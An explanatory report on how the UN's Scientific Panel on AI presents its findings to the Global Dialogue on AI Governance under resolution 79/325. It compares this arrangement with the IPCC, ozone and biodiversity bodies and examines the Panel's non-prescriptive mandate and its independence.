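# How the UN's Scientific Panel on AI Reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

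## What the 2025 resolution set up and how it connects the two bodies

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts who assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence for the United Nations. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI. The UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, created both in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The resolution's strongest link between the two is the requirement that the Panel present a report at the Dialogue each year.

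### Who sits on them and what they produce

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the full text of resolution 79/325, sets three-year terms for Panel members, who serve in their personal capacity and do not represent a government or employer. The UN Secretary-General publishes an open call with criteria and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly appoints. He must weigh expertise in AI and related fields, a range of disciplines, and regional and gender balance, with "due consideration" for people nominated by states. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and continue to do so in office. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the first Panel, according to the United Nations'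 *FAQ*, and the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026.

The Panel's members elect two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three Vice-Chairs. The Panel may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. It synthesises and analyses existing research, and must produce one summary report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning it should inform decisions without recommending a particular one. The Panel may also produce thematic briefs, which are shorter papers on one subject, whenever it thinks one is necessary.

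The Dialogue has no members and is open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders". It meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, always alongside an existing UN event. In 2026 that was the AI for Good summit, run by the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU); in 2027 it will be a UN forum on science, technology and innovation. The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each Dialogue, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. These Dialogue Co-Chairs choose the main topics, and the Assembly gave them seven subject areas to draw on, including safe and trustworthy systems, the shortage of skills and computing power in poorer countries, human rights, and open-source models. After each Dialogue, the Co-Chairs write their own summary, which states do not negotiate.

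### From the 2024 Compact to the adopted text

The idea of pairing a scientific panel with a universal dialogue came from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of an advisory body that the Secretary-General convened in 2023. In September 2024 member states took up the proposal in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, but left the terms undecided. Two months later the President of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan, to lead the negotiation, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The talks began on 17 January 2025 and produced a first full draft on 19 March and four revisions by 17 July, according to the United Nations' timetable, *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

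The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), in which Chan and Gómez summed up the first consultations, said that the Panel would publish its reports before the Dialogue and that the Dialogue could suggest areas for the Panel to assess. The first draft required the Dialogue Co-Chairs to pass participants' suggestions on to the Panel Co-Chairs. The International Chamber of Commerce, which printed the draft clause by clause with its comments (ICC, 2025), welcomed this requirement because the two bodies would then work in tandem.

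The first revision of the draft resolution went further by proposing a "Plenary on AI", according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a bulletin from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The Plenary would be a new subsidiary of the General Assembly and would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give the Panel input.

The second revision (rev 2) of 4 June dropped most of these mechanisms, including the Plenary on AI and the channel from the Dialogue back to the Panel. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that the drafters also added "non-prescriptive" and removed the names of the UN offices that were to run the secretariat. The table compares the provisions that matter for the link between the two bodies in rev 2, rev 3 and rev 4 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities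 for the Establishment and Functioning* and in the text that the Assembly adopted.

| Provision | Rev 2 (4 June) | Rev 3 (24 June) | Rev 4 (17 July) | Adopted text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | Panel presents it at the Dialogue | Same | Same | Same |
| Updates to the General Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year, with the Panel Co-Chairs | Same as rev 4 |
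| Political result on AI governance | A "substantive chapter" in the 2027 review of the Compact | A General Assembly resolution before the review | A negotiated declaration, as an input to the review | "Common understandings", as an input to the review |
| Who leads the work on it | Not specified | Two facilitators, whom the Assembly's President appoints | The facilitators of the review | The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue |
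| UN agencies | No provision | Panel and Dialogue "shall contribute" alongside them on capacity-building | Agencies should take the work of both bodies into consideration | Same as rev 4 |
| Future of both bodies | "Shall be reviewed" in 2027 | Assembly "may" consider and decide on it | Same as rev 3 | Same as rev 3 |
| Military AI | Only the Compact has a non-military scope | The resolution has one too | So do the activities of both bodies | Same as rev 4 |

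The duty to present the report stayed the same throughout the talks, while states bargained over what should follow from the meeting. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes the plan for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance as a contentious point. Later versions replaced it first with a declaration, which states would still have had to negotiate and adopt, and then with "common understandings", which need not take any particular form.

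Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) presented rev 4 as the final draft and put it under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. The deadline was one o'clock the next afternoon. The adopted version differs from rev 4 in several places, so negotiations continued after the deadline. Besides the change to common understandings, negotiators restored the cap of two members per nationality and the "due consideration" for states' nominees, both of which rev 4 had dropped.

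The Assembly then adopted the resolution without a vote. Iraq's delegation, speaking for the G77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalled eight months of talks in which the bloc had pressed for "a clear outcome for the dialogue" and for continuity of both bodies under a strong intergovernmental framework. The Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus, though the final wording is soft on both points. Denmark's delegate explained at the same sitting that the European Union's priorities had been the Panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to more than governments (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The resolution largely preserved both.

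The wording on military AI became stricter with each draft. In rev 2, the phrase "non-military domain" describes only the Compact. Even so, Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, objected in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that such a limit might exclude dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. Despite this objection, under the adopted preamble the resolution and the activities of both bodies "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". The Assembly did not define those purposes. The resolution also has no test for deciding how much of a dual-use system's use the Panel may examine, for example when an image-recognition model can sort both crop photographs and drone footage.

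### What each provision requires

The General Assembly can instruct the UN's own bodies and officials by resolution, but most of what it asks of member states is a recommendation. Resolution 79/325 assigns duties to the Panel, the Secretary-General and the Dialogue Co-Chairs, but none to any government.

Paragraph 1(e) requires the Panel to present its annual report at the Dialogue, and paragraph 5 lists the presentation among the meeting's components, so whoever organises the Dialogue must make room for it. The Assembly set no minimum length for the presentation and did not require a debate afterwards. It also dropped the elements paper's idea that the report should come out before the meeting. The Panel could therefore lawfully publish the report on the morning of the presentation, which would leave delegates with nothing to prepare from.

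**Updates to the General Assembly (paragraph 1(d)).** The Panel Co-Chairs report to the full Assembly "up to twice a year to hear views". This sets a maximum but no minimum, so read literally, it allows a year without any update. Governments can comment directly on the Panel's work at these sessions, which is the nearest thing they have to a means of steering it. The Panel has to hear their requests but does not have to follow them. At the first session, on 19 June 2026, the EU's delegate proposed subjects for thematic briefs, including children, labour markets and cybersecurity, and the G77 asked how the Panel expected its work to feed into UN negotiations, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

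**Common understandings (paragraph 8).** The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. They are required only to consult, since two ambassadors cannot oblige the rest to agree. The results go to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, due in September 2027. In the consultations, the Co-Chairs must take into account the summaries of previous Dialogues and "contributions from other stakeholders". Paragraph 8 does not mention the Panel's report, and neither did any of the drafts in the table. Rev 2 did list the Dialogues' "discussions" as well as their summaries, and those discussions would have included anything delegates said about the report. According to the UN's FAQ, the Panel's reports and briefs "will feed into" the 2027 review. The resolution allows this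 but does not require anyone to ensure it happens.

**Use by UN agencies (paragraph 9).** The Assembly encourages, but does not require, UN agencies, funds and programmes to "take into consideration" what the Panel and the Dialogue contribute when they help countries build capacity in AI, within their existing mandates and budgets. This covers a Panel finding on, say, system safety only if the finding bears on capacity-building.

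**Secretariat and funding (paragraphs 10 and 11).** The Secretary-General must arrange staff support for both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", so the resolution provides no new money. In practice, the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The drafters had removed all three organisations from the text in rev 2. The Assembly also encourages voluntary contributions from states, companies, foundations and other donors, which must be made public. At the June 2026 session, Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's two Co-Chairs, credited a single in-person meeting in Madrid with getting the first report done in time, and asked states to keep funding such meetings.

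**Renewal (paragraph 12).** The Assembly may, but does not have to, decide at the 2027 review whether to continue both bodies' terms of reference. The resolution should be clearer about what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. It has no expiry date, and paragraph 5 calls for a Dialogue every year, so the natural reading is that both bodies continue. The first members' terms run until 11 February 2029, as Minkara (2026) notes for the UN's information centre in Washington, which is about seventeen months after the review. But venues are fixed only for 2026 and 2027, and a body that depends on donations and borrowed staff can shrink or stop working even if no one votes to close it.

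### What the text leaves out

Governments can tie themselves to a scientific body by setting its questions (commissioning), by accepting its text before publication (approval), or by accepting a duty to act on its findings or at least respond to them (uptake). Resolution 79/325 contains none of these. The Panel decides what to assess within the broad field of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Governments do not approve its report, whereas they approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. The UN bureaucracy does not approve the report either, and its FAQ describes the Panel's findings as "not subject to UN review or approval".

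For the Dialogue, the gap matters most in whether the Panel's report gets used. Participants need not discuss the report after hearing it, and the Dialogue Co-Chairs need not mention it in their summary. El Salvador, which co-chaired the first Dialogue with Estonia, said at the June 2026 session that the Panel is meant to supply evidence and the Dialogue to consider what it implies for policy. The resolution ensures that the evidence is presented at the Dialogue, but what happens next depends on who attends and what they choose to do.

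### One finding on its way to the 2027 review

Suppose, as an invented example, that the Panel's 2026 report had found that speech-recognition tools in public clinics make errors four times as often with speakers of small languages as with speakers of English, and that few developers publish error rates by language. The finding would have to pass through six stages to reach the 2027 review by the route in the resolution, and it could be dropped at any of them without anyone breaching the resolution.

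1. *Drafting.* The Panel chooses the report's contents. If its members cannot agree on the finding, they can leave it out, and no government has the power to put it back.
2. *Presentation.* The Panel must present the report, which is not the same as presenting everything in it. With a short slot, the speakers might never get to the clinics.
3. *Discussion.* The "linguistic" implications of AI are among the subjects in paragraph 4, so there is a natural place for the finding. But the Dialogue Co-Chairs pick the main topics and might prefer others, and no delegation has to respond even if the subject comes up.
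4. *The Co-Chairs' summary.* The resolution has no rule on what the summary must contain. This is probably the most dangerous stage, because the summaries are the only record of the Dialogue that paragraph 8 carries forward.
5. *Consultations on common understandings.* Say the summary gives the clinics one sentence. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue must take the summary into account, and they can do so in good faith while governments settle on other priorities, or on none.
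6. *The review.* The common understandings arrive as "an input". Delegations can build on them or set them aside.

The finding could still be taken up, but only if someone chooses to do so. The government of a country with many small languages could raise it at any stage from the third onwards. The Panel could devote a thematic brief to it, or its Co-Chairs could raise it at the General Assembly. A patients' group could submit it to the consultations as a stakeholder contribution, and a UN agency that trains health workers could act on it without waiting for the review.

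A finding that first appears in the 2027 report has less time to be considered before the review, because the second Dialogue meets in May 2027, about four months before the review. If the consultations on common understandings finish before that meeting's summary is ready, the only Dialogue summary they can use is the one from 2026.

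## How climate, ozone and biodiversity science reach governments, and how the AI design differs

The older bodies that bring climate, ozone and biodiversity science to governments each have at least one of the ties missing from resolution 79/325: commissioning, approval and uptake. Each tie can be weak or strong. When commissioning work, governments may simply invite a body to study a question, or they may also decide the outline, budget and delivery date. They can approve a whole report in one decision or debate every sentence. Uptake can require them to discuss the findings, answer them, or reconsider a rule because of them.

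### The IPCC and the climate convention

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a body of 195 governments. Scientists write its reports, but government delegates decide its business in a plenary. Under the IPCC (2013) rules of procedure, a meeting of experts first drafts an outline. The plenary then decides whether to produce the report and agrees its scope, schedule and budget. Smaller elected bodies choose the authors, largely from lists that governments and observer organisations supply. Drafts go through three rounds of comment, first by experts, then by experts and governments together, and finally by governments on the summary.

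Governments examine some parts of a report more closely than others. They "approve" the Summary for Policymakers through "detailed, line by line discussion and agreement". They "accept" the underlying chapters as a whole, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not gone through the wording. Apart from minor corrections, authors may then change the chapters only to make them consistent with the approved summary (IPCC factsheet, 2024). A sentence negotiated by governments can therefore lead to edits in the chapter it summarises.

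Delegates bargain hard over the summary because its short sentences get used in ministers' speeches and treaty negotiations, as Hughes (2024) points out in *The Politics of Approval*. In 2023 they spent a week on the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report, and the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened it, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. Suppose the invented finding about speech recognition in clinics went through the same procedure. A country with a large speech-software industry would struggle to remove the chapter with the error rates, but it could press for "four times as often" to become "more often" in the summary, which is the part most ministers would see.

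The IPCC reports to governments that have also signed a treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The treaty's members meet every year as the Conference of the Parties (COP). The treaty's Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), a standing committee open to all members, considers the IPCC's reports and drafts conclusions. The reports also feed into the global stocktake, which assesses the world's progress under the 2015 Paris Agreement every five years. The stocktake is meant to guide national emissions targets. The IPCC says its 2023 synthesis report gave the first stocktake "direct scientific input".

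### The 1.5 °C report

In 2015 the COP invited the IPCC to report by 2018 on the effects of 1.5 °C of global warming, and the IPCC accepted. In October 2018 more than 500 participants from over 130 countries met in Incheon, South Korea, to agree on the report's summary line by line, and worked through the last night to finish it, according to *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks.

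SBSTA took up the report two months later in Katowice, Poland. The Maldives, speaking for small island states, wanted the conclusions to "welcome" the report rather than just "note" it, and the EU, the least developed countries and many others agreed. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia objected. The United States said that the IPCC's acceptance of the report did not mean that the US had endorsed it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018* (2018). The news story *200 countries in climate summit 'welcome' scientific report* quotes a US State Department statement that to welcome the report "would denote endorsement". Delegates then tried "welcome the effort of the IPCC experts", but many found this too weak. SBSTA works by consensus, so a few objections were enough to push the item to its next session.

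A week later, the COP worked around the word by welcoming the "timely completion" of the IPCC's report instead of the report itself. Its decision also thanks the IPCC, invites governments to use the information and asks SBSTA to consider the report in June 2019 (UNFCCC, *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session*, 2019). At that session, SBSTA agreed that the report "reflects the best available science" and declared its work on the item complete (UNFCCC, 2019). Governments did not discuss the findings substantively, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–27 June 2019* (2019). Saudi Arabia and Iran had worked to keep the text procedural and to avoid an explicit link to the national commitments due in 2020, according to IDDRI, a French policy institute.

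This formal link was strong because the COP had asked for the report, governments had approved its summary, and SBSTA had a place for it on the agenda. Because of the link, the report was written and governments had to deal with it at three successive sittings, where opponents had to object in front of everyone else. But the link could not make governments discuss the findings or act on them.

The case also weakens the usual argument for approval, that it binds states to the text. The United States belonged to the body that approved the summary in October, but in December it denied that it had endorsed the findings. Approval may have narrowed the dispute, since the Bulletin's account of the December session records objections to the verb but none to any particular finding.

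### The dispute over the next reports

Governments that set a report's schedule can also delay the report. The IPCC's seventh assessment will have three main reports, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions. By October 2026, governments had failed at six meetings in a row to agree when to publish them, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). IISD's *IPCC 63 Reveals Entrenched Positions on AR7 Workplan* notes that governments had approved the timetables for the previous two assessments with little difficulty.

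Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports finished by the end of the second global stocktake in late 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that more time would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviews and let more countries take part, according to Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*.

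This argument has some merit. Bomzan (2026) points out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that the IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025, so the faster schedule would leave them less than three years. But Climate Analytics (2025), a climate policy institute, calculates that the whole cycle would still last about six and a half years, much like the previous two. The point about participation is the weakest, because the least developed countries, which have few reviewers to spare, are themselves asking for the earlier dates.

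Delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four timetables in October 2026. Two would deliver all three reports by September or October 2028, and the other two would push one or two reports into 2029. Even under the faster two, the report on impacts would come out in July 2028, a month after the stocktake's technical phase ends. The meeting overran, many delegations from poor and island states had to leave, and the talks ended without a decision (Varadhan, 2026, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*).

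On 4 December 2026 governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off deciding the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports would be ready for the stocktake only if governments settled the dates by the end of 2026, so if he was right, the full set will come too late.

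The AI Panel is better protected against this kind of delay. No government can hold up the Panel's annual report by refusing to agree on a date, though donors can still withhold money.

### Ozone and biodiversity

The ozone treaty does more to ensure that governments use scientific findings. Under Article 6 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), governments must reassess their controls on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each reassessment, they must convene expert panels and decide who sits on them and what they will examine. The panels then have a year to report. Article 6 does not require governments to approve the panels' reports.

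Governments may then tighten the controls on the basis of the assessment. They must try for consensus, but as a last resort a two-thirds majority can decide, if it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party to the treaty, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice. In 1987 governments agreed only to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. Later adjustments required developed countries to stop almost all use by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

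Even here, governments "shall" assess the controls but only "may" change them, so a meeting that studied the evidence and left every control as it was would still comply with the treaty. If governments do change the controls, the changes can become law without a new treaty.

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is closer to the IPCC. Governments help define its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, and a plenary of member states sets its rules. Tony Oweke, who represented the G77 and China in UN negotiations on AI, describes this arrangement in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* and says an IPBES assessment cycle takes three years, compared with six to seven for the IPCC.

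IPBES has no treaty of its own. The Convention on Biological Diversity is a separate agreement, and its members decide for themselves what to do with an IPBES assessment. The global biodiversity framework they adopted in 2022 cites the 2019 IPBES assessment as evidence that biodiversity is declining. This is the most encouraging precedent for the Panel, since it shows that science can enter a negotiated text even when negotiators have no duty to use it. However, these negotiators were already writing a framework that needed a scientific basis.

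### The International AI Safety Report

An earlier international assessment of AI, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, now one of the Panel's Co-Chairs, leads it. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and full reports followed in January 2025 for the Paris summit and in February 2026 for the New Delhi summit.

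Its remit is narrower than the Panel's. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task, and concentrates on their capabilities, their risks and how developers and governments might reduce those risks. The Panel must also cover AI's opportunities and wider effects on society, and its remit includes specialised systems, such as one that only reads X-rays.

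About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have nominated representatives who comment on drafts of the report, though its writers have the final say. The Panel does not offer governments this channel. However, the Panel has a General Assembly mandate and a guaranteed place at the Dialogue, while the report has no such mandate and is written for a series of summits whose hosts choose their own agendas.

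The two groups' work overlaps heavily on the risks of general-purpose AI, since both synthesise much the same research. If their reports agree, they could reinforce each other. If they differed on, say, how likely AI is to help someone build a biological weapon, a government could cite whichever suited it. Because Bengio has a role in both groups, the reports are less likely to contradict each other by accident, but their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement between entirely separate groups would be.

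### What approval costs and what it buys

The table compares the five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Commissioning | Approval | Uptake | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC and UNFCCC | Plenary sets scope, schedule and budget; COP can invite reports | Summary line by line; chapters as a whole | SBSTA considers reports; stocktake draws on them; no duty to act | 6–7 years |
| Ozone panels and Montreal Protocol | Governments choose experts and set their terms | Not required by Article 6 | Governments must reassess controls and may tighten them | Up to 4 years |
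| IPBES | Governments help define questions | Summary, by governments | Other bodies decide for themselves | About 3 years |
| International AI Safety Report | Remit from the 2023 summit | None; nominees comment | None | About 1 year |
| The Panel and the Dialogue | None; Panel hears views | None | Panel must present; governments need not respond | 1 year |

An assessment cycle as long as the IPCC's would be too slow for AI. A report begun in 2019 and published in 2026 would have followed an outline written before ChatGPT existed. But government approval takes up only part of that time. The final approval session lasts about a week, and much of the remaining time is spent choosing authors and writing three very large volumes. Governments also approve IPBES summaries, and IPBES assessments take about half as long.

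But even a fast version would be too slow for an annual report. The IPCC's rules normally require at least six weeks for expert review and eight for each of the two rounds that involve governments. A week for approval brings the total to 23 weeks, about as long as the Panel had for its entire preliminary report, from appointment in February 2026 to publication in July.

The drawback of the Panel's speed and independence is that no government has accepted its findings, so any government can dismiss them as the opinion of 40 individuals. A government that wanted to dismiss an IPCC summary would have to explain why its own delegates had let the text through. The United States dismissed one in 2018 and had to explain itself.

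During the negotiations on the Panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a light role in guiding its administration and governance, while developed countries strongly opposed any route for political influence, according to Council on Foreign Relations fellow Oweke. That dispute was about control over the scientists. The ozone treaty suggests another option, because its duty falls on governments after the experts have finished. For example, the Assembly could have required the Dialogue's Co-Chairs to record how governments responded to each main finding, without giving any government a say in what the Panel wrote.

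### A scientific panel without a treaty

The Panel resembles the IPCC in its scientific work, since both synthesise existing research for governments, but less in what happens afterwards. The UNFCCC's members have obligations that a scientific finding can bear on, which is why they fought in Katowice over whether to "welcome" an IPCC report. The Dialogue has no negotiated text that could welcome or note the Panel's report, so a government that dislikes a finding has nothing to block. A lack of objections to a presentation is therefore weak evidence that governments agree with it.

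The ozone comparison is even weaker. Article 6 works because the treaty contains limits on named chemicals, and new evidence can lead directly to a lower limit. Governments have no equivalent global limits on AI that they could adjust in response to the Panel's findings.

An AI treaty could still follow the panel's creation. The IPCC was established in 1988 and published its first assessment in 1990, two years before governments adopted the UNFCCC, which gave them a formal setting for acting on the science. But the General Assembly had already opened negotiations on a climate convention by the end of 1990, whereas for AI it has asked only for "common understandings" on priorities.

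Diplomats had modest expectations before the first Dialogue. At a meeting in February 2026, they described its task as building trust and shared understanding, and linked its credibility to concrete outcomes, "even if incremental", according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). Their closest equivalent to the Paris Agreement's global stocktake is the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. The stocktake takes place every five years, so a report that misses one can inform the next, but the General Assembly has scheduled only one review of the Compact.

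## Why the Panel gives evidence but no recommendations, and how independent it is

The General Assembly told the Panel to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" but did not define either term. Panel Co-Chair Yoshua Bengio told the Assembly in June 2026 that "policy-relevant" means the Panel picks what matters for the decisions governments face from a huge scientific literature. "Non-prescriptive" rules out recommendations, though it is not always easy to tell what counts as one.

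### Where evidence turns into advice

Take the invented finding about speech recognition in clinics. The Panel could put it in three ways:

- A finding: "These tools make errors four times as often with speakers of small languages as with speakers of English."
- A conditional: "If states want fewer such errors, the evidence favours making developers publish error rates by language."
- A recommendation: "States should make developers publish error rates by language."

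The rule plainly permits the finding and forbids the recommendation. It should also permit the conditional, because a government that thinks a publication duty would cost too much can accept it and still do nothing. But no government would admit to wanting more errors in clinics, so the conditional is almost a recommendation. The Panel could make it more neutral by also stating which policy the evidence favours for a competing aim, such as getting the tools into clinics quickly.

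A finding with no recommendation can also steer readers. If the Panel gave the tools' error rates but left out how many patients see a nurse sooner because of them, readers would lean towards restricting the tools.

The Panel's first report did not always avoid making recommendations. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that "more sustained processes are needed" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting them. "Needed" is in effect a recommendation. The report stays closer to evidence when it warns that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use in languages and cultures for which nobody has adapted and tested them, although "ready" still depends on how many errors a health ministry, for example, will tolerate.

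### The argument for the rule

The Panel Co-Chairs gave their longest defence of the rule on 1 July 2026, at the press conference that launched the report. They argued that recommendations would politicise the Panel, that people would then stop trusting its findings, and that the Dialogue exists to supply the value judgements that recommendations need.

According to the automatic United Nations transcript, Bengio argued that truth and preferences are different kinds of things, and that mixing them distorts the truth. His example was the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. That example also weakens his argument, because the IPCC does not prescribe policy either, yet governments still fight over its findings, as they did in Katowice over the 1.5 °C report. A finding that would be expensive to act on will attract opponents whether or not scientists attach advice to it. The rule against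 recommendations will not keep politics out of the Panel's work, but it is still useful because it gives governments one less reason to attack the Panel.

Maria Ressa, the other Panel Co-Chair, is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. She told reporters that avoiding prescription makes the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Her point about trust is plausible for a new body with no track record. The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations either, as the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes.

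Still, organisations can give advice and keep people's trust. Bengio said at the press conference that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had earned a good reputation for solid recommendations by waiting for strong evidence, though he doubted that such caution suits the speed of AI. A reporter from Agence France-Presse said that the IPCC had spent years describing the science and that this had not worked. Bengio replied that scientists can join policy debates outside the Panel, as he and Ressa do. That keeps advice out of the report, but governments may find it hard to tell which role either of them is speaking in.

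The premise about the Dialogue is the weakest, because governments could leave Geneva without prescribing anything. Ressa said that the "prescribing happens next week in Geneva", once the Panel had handed over its report. But the only document the resolution requires from the Dialogue is its Co-Chairs' summary, and the United Nations FAQ describes the Dialogue as "not a regulatory or enforcement body".

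The division of work also relies on governments being able to turn findings into policy themselves. The Panel's members wrote that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Those countries would probably gain most from advice.

These arguments justify keeping "should" out of the report, but they don't justify leaving out conditional statements, such as "if a government wants X, then Y would help." A small ministry could use such statements, and its government would still choose the aim.

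### The General Assembly's first exchange with the Panel

On 19 June 2026, the Panel Co-Chairs spent almost three hours responding to the General Assembly. The United Nations transcript is machine-generated and contains obvious errors, such as a reference to the Panel having 42 members, so the general meaning of each speech is more reliable than the exact wording.

Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", including some for developing countries. India, a member of the bloc, endorsed that statement, but its delegate asked the Panel to keep strictly to its mandate and avoid policy prescription. The EU's delegate accepted the limit and asked how the Panel would tell governments that its findings clearly called for action "without overstepping its mandate".

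Replying after the first eleven statements, Bengio addressed whether the Panel produces recommendations. He said "the answer is it doesn't", because it would quickly become politicised. Ressa added that making policy was the governments' job. Moments later, according to the transcript, she said "we recommend, but you must create and implement policies". This is probably a slip or a transcription error, since it contradicts everything else she and Bengio said about recommendations that day.

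Some delegates still asked for recommendations. China's delegate, now speaking only for China, hoped for ones that were "practical, effective, and actionable", and the delegates of Kenya and the Philippines also wanted them. These delegates may simply have been reading statements written before the meeting. Russia's delegate called for a politically neutral text and, in the same speech, asked which steps the Panel thought would ensure human oversight of AI. Switzerland's delegate agreed with India, saying that drafting political recommendations was not the Panel's role.

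The UK's delegate then repeated the EU's question about how to convey a clear need for action. In their closing replies, the Panel Co-Chairs talked about AI agents, cyberattacks, neglected languages, child safety and systems that design their own successors, but neither answered the question. Bengio had come closest to an answer earlier, when he told the Assembly that strong evidence will always lag behind the technology and that governments should therefore consider how much is at stake with each risk.

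So the Panel can signal urgency by describing how bad a harm could be and how uncertain it is, and leave calls for action to others. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made such a call at the July launch, telling governments "do not wait". He then left the press conference to the Panel's Co-Chairs out of respect for the Panel's independence.

The United States did not speak at the June meeting, so the exchange doesn't show whether it wants recommendations or supports the limit. This is a large gap because the preliminary report estimates that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers.

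### Independence from governments

According to Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, the G77 wanted the light guiding role that developed countries opposed, and also wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts. The result favours the developed countries, since governments' nominees get only "due consideration".

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise. To encourage political buy-in, an advisory council would be able to amend the wording of the Panel's report by a two-thirds majority, but the Assembly did not adopt this or anything similar.

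Panel members are also UN "experts on mission", a status for which each promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. They can still have ties to governments. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, chairs the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, Ukraine's delegation raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

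Money is another possible source of influence. The Panel's secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund for contributions that made the Panel's work possible. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the acknowledgement gives no amounts or conditions. They do not treat this as evidence that donors have captured the Panel, but they want donors to pay into a common pool so that nobody can trace a particular output to one government's money.

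They also find it unclear whether governments filter the Panel's text. This doubt seems unwarranted, since the report doesn't need governments' approval and the Panel "exercised full discretion" over its content. A better reason for concern is the members' offer, at the end of the report, to take on "new tasks as set by Member States". If governments accepted, they would gain some of the power to commission work that the resolution withheld from them. The Panel could still protect its independence by publishing every request and its reasons for accepting or refusing.

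### Independence from companies

Governments agreed much more easily that the Panel needed protection from technology companies. Even so, Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large US technology firm. They can be identified from the United Nations' *Panel Members* as Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who leads research at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce.

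Oweke's count leaves out companies elsewhere. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI models, and Román Orús co-founded the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, though he now runs a research laboratory in China.

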